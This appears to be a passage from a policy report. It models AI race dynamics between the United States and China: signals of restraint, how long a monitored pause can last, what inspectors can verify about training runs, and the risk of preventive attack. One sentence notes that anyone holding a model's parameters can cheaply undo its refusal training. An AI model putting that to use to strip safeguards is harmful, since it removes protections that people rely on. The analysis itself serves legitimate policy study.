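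Changing one payoff restores separation. Suppose an aggressive developer thinks that if it leaves its advantage unused, the rival will build its own powerful AI and become dangerous, and it values this outcome at −5. Let the penalty be 15. If the developer accepts the penalty, it loses 5 whether or not it exploits its advantage. If it refuses and is attacked, it loses only 4, so it refuses. Separation requires the loss from an unused advantage to be at least 4 and the penalty to be at least 14. Separation is also less peaceful than pooling, because the rival attacks the developer that refuses.

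Even after this change, upfront spending cannot distinguish a restrained developer from an aggressive one, because the aggressive developer gains more from avoiding an attack and so will spend at least as much.

It is hard to find a penalty that would still hurt a state with a decisive advantage. Such a state may not care what foreign governments think of it, and its voters may not mind a broken promise to an adversary. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in another jurisdiction, which could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. But a loss that looks large today might be trivial to a country that powerful AI had made much richer, and that country might be able to take the chips back by force.

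A restrained government may also be replaced by an aggressive one. Patell and Guest calculate that the rival will attack despite a signal of restraint if the chance that a restrained developer turns aggressive is greater than the rival's loss from attacking divided by its loss from being exploited. With the numbers used here, this threshold is 4/10, the same as in the near/far example. However, a penalty large enough for pooling would also restrain an ordinary aggressive government, so the change is dangerous only if the new government would gain more from dominance than it would lose from the penalty.

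Inspecting the developer's progress would not solve this version of the commitment problem, because inspections do not reveal intentions. In this model the rival already knows that the advantage is coming, so it has nothing to learn from inspectors.

Patell and Guest think that real adversaries would be less certain. An adversary might doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that it would use it for conquest. If the adversary puts the first at 60 per cent, the second at 70 per cent given the first, and the third at 80 per cent given both, the overall risk is about 34 per cent, already below the threshold of 40 per cent. In that case even a weak signal of restraint helps to keep the peace, and so does evidence that the developer is further from a decisive advantage than the adversary thought.

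### How long a pause can last

States could agree to stop instead of promising restraint later. The working paper *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, November 2026) models a pause between a leader and a follower. The model is meant to apply to Plan A of the AI Futures Project, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, pause their most advanced work in 2035 and restart it in 2040. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres.

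The danger during a pause is that one side will advance secretly. In Gan's example, the follower starts six months behind. If it cheated from the first day while the leader stood still, it would need 12 months to catch up rather than six. At first, 81 per cent of its progress comes from copying the leader, and copying slows as less remains to be copied.

The leader has less time to respond to cheating as the pause goes on. Neither side's AI improves during the pause, but both keep adding chips, so a follower that starts cheating later has more computing power for its research and needs less time to catch up. In the example, both sides' computing power doubles every six months, and the leader's time to respond falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two.

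The game uses these payoffs for each country:

- C = 2.5 if both pause.
- T = 3.2 if it cheats and the other does not respond.
- R = 1.0 if both race.
- S = 0.6 if it waits while the other advances.

Monitoring discovers a secret advance at an average rate of m times a month. If the response window is w months, the chance of discovery in time is 1 − e^(−mw). The other country then restarts its own programme, and the cheater gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. Cheating does not pay if

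m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(T − R)/(C − R)].

Here ξ is ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383. With a window of 12 months, monitoring must make about 0.032 discoveries a month, which gives a 32 per cent chance of catching a cheat in time. A cheater's expected payoff is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as it would get by complying.

Monitoring costs each country 27m, and neither will accept a cost above the 1.5 that it gains from a pause compared with a race. This limits m to 1.5/27, or 0.056 a month. The minimum m that deters cheating reaches this limit when the window is 0.383/0.056, or about 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that level at month 18.9, and after that any monitoring strict enough to deter cheating would cost each country more than it gains from the pause.

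| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Discoveries needed per month | Payoff from pausing, after paying for monitoring | Payoff from racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

Month 18.9 depends on the payoffs and monitoring cost that Gan assumes, so it is not a forecast. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation can last to month 31.8, but if it costs twice as much, there is no agreement. If the leader needs a month to restart its programme, the date falls to month 14.8. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, so at the original monitoring cost the two could never agree to pause.

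The result also depends on treating a temporary lead as decisive. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and reaches the most advanced level first, in month 39.6. If only the first to reach that level gains a decisive advantage, this follower would gain little by cheating.

The leader's threat to restart may not be credible either. The payoffs above are based on lower risks of catastrophe than Gan's simulation, where a race that begins at the start of the pause ends in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time. With the simulated risks, the leader would at first rather let the follower cheat than race. Its threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation is then possible only until month 10.4.

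In Gan's model, a country that discovers cheating resumes the race rather than attacking. If it would attack instead, leaving the cheater with a payoff of 0 rather than 1.0, a 22 per cent chance of discovery would be enough to deter cheating. The critical window would fall to about 4.4 months, and cooperation could last until about month 31. But the threat to attack is credible only if the other country prefers attacking to restarting its own programme, which seems doubtful between nuclear-armed states.

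With only enough monitoring to deter a secret advance, a country that attempted one anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. To keep its chance of success below 10 per cent at the start of the pause, monitoring would need a discovery rate of 0.19 a month, more than three times what either country would pay for. A rival that fears for its survival may want that much certainty, which an agreement that satisfies Gan's conditions would not provide.

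### What outsiders can check

Gan treats monitoring as something that countries can buy. In *Proving the Negative*, an article for War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) asks what monitoring would involve. Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China declare in advance any *training run* (producing an AI model on a large number of chips) that uses more than a set amount of computation.

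Computing power is the easiest thing to check because large data centres are visible and use a great deal of electricity, and advanced chips come from a concentrated supply chain. An agreement could require operators to hand over logs. Chips might also produce cryptographic records that show how much work they had done without revealing what it was. Daley says we can only conjecture whether such methods would protect secrets against a hostile state.

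The computers that inspectors want to check may also serve commercial customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. Someone who knows how the chips are connected and how heavily the owner uses them can work out how fast a country could expand its AI effort and where its weak points are. Coe and Vaynman describe this trade-off between transparency and security. Daley adds that AI makes the trade-off worse, since better analysis can extract more secrets from the same data, including data that inspectors collected years earlier.

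Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, are more optimistic. They expect a project to build *superintelligence* (AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks) to be separate from the rest of the economy and easy to tell apart from civilian AI. That might be true of a secret government laboratory. It is less likely if companies develop the most advanced AI and sell it to the public, since the same data centre could then be used for permitted or forbidden work.

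A training run is harder to check than a building. A developer can spread one across several companies or countries so that no single part exceeds the limit. A verification system also has to discover the run before it ends, because the developer can copy a finished model, and bombing the data centre would then not destroy it. Daley notes that discovering the run later provides information but no warning.

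Capability tests can show what a model does during the test, but proving that a developer has nothing dangerous is much harder. Patell and Guest explain that a rival would have to believe two things: that the models it knows about cannot or will not help with an attack, and that there are no others. Testing cannot establish the second. Doing so would probably require tracking most of the country's computing power. The first can also become false after the test, because anyone who holds a model's internal parameters can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests.

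Algorithmic advances are the hardest to check. A better method lets a developer get more from the same chips, so a limit on computation gradually stops limiting capability. If better methods halved the computation needed each year, after three years a training run at the limit would achieve what today takes eight times as much computation. Models can also gain abilities by using more computation on each answer, without a new training run. A developer has no obvious way to prove that it has not found a better method.

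If inspectors can account for a developer's chips, they might be able to show that it lacks the computing power for a large training run. This would not prove that the developer is far from powerful AI, and it would become weaker evidence of that as better methods reduce the computing power needed. By contrast, the amount of material needed for a nuclear bomb stays roughly the same.

How much uncertainty to accept is partly a political decision. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Neither number followed from what seismometers could detect, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspections. Daley expects opponents of an AI agreement to demand ever more access in the same way, and expects their demands to increase the other side's fear of spying.

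Much of this remains a proposal. In August 2026 Daley described monitoring between the United States and China as a hypothetical case and suggested starting with national or unofficial trials. In November Gan still treated an inspected pause as a future plan. Since 2024, government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested some companies' models before release, but they depend on the companies' cooperation. The institutes report to their own governments, so a rival such as China has little reason to treat a clean result as proof.

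### Would a rival attack?

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence would invite an attack on the leader. They begin with two assumptions that people who favour racing often make: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about their survival. If both are true, a country that is losing the race should see the leader's programme as a threat to its existence. It might then attack data centres and chip factories, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, in the hope of keeping the war limited. (Katzke and Futerman call this preemptive, but in the sense used here it is preventive.)

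They see three ways to avoid this danger in a race. The rival might not realise how important the technology is, the leader might keep its programme secret, or the rival might believe that it could still win. They rule out the first because it contradicts their assumptions, and they think secrecy is probably impossible at the scale required. The third requires a close race, and in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, states take the greatest risks with safety when the race is close.

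Researchers disagree widely about how likely such an attack is. Patell and Guest place *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, at the high end. It argues that rivals would sabotage any state's attempt to dominate through AI, by means ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. At the low end, Patell and Guest place *Six ways AI could cause the next big war, and why it probably won't* (2025), by Zachary Burdette and colleagues at the RAND Corporation.

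The disagreement is partly about whether AI could give a state a decisive advantage. Against a nuclear power, AI would have to reduce the expected damage from retaliation to a level the attacker could accept. Patell and Guest say this would require several demanding technical conditions to be met. But they point out that a government might attack because it wrongly believed that such an advantage was coming.

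The risk of a preventive attack also depends on the kind of attack. Suppose that in the near/far example, bombing a nuclear-armed developer's data centres would reduce the rival's payoff by 6 and succeed half the time. The attack threshold would be 6/(10 × 0.5), or 1.2, so the rival would not attack even if it were certain that the developer was near. If a covert cyberattack would reduce the rival's payoff by only 1 and succeed three times in ten, the threshold would be 1/(10 × 0.3), or about 0.33. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how sabotage could be likely in a race where bombing is very unlikely.

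The other main question is whether AI will improve gradually or in a sudden jump. Katzke and Futerman accept that if it improves gradually, other states can probably keep up, and no single state gains a decisive advantage. A rival would then have less reason to launch a preventive attack, because there would be no clear date after which it was too late. A sudden jump would give the rival more reason to attack, but inspectors would have less time to see the jump coming, and a developer that was far from it one month might not be able to show that it would still be far from it the next.
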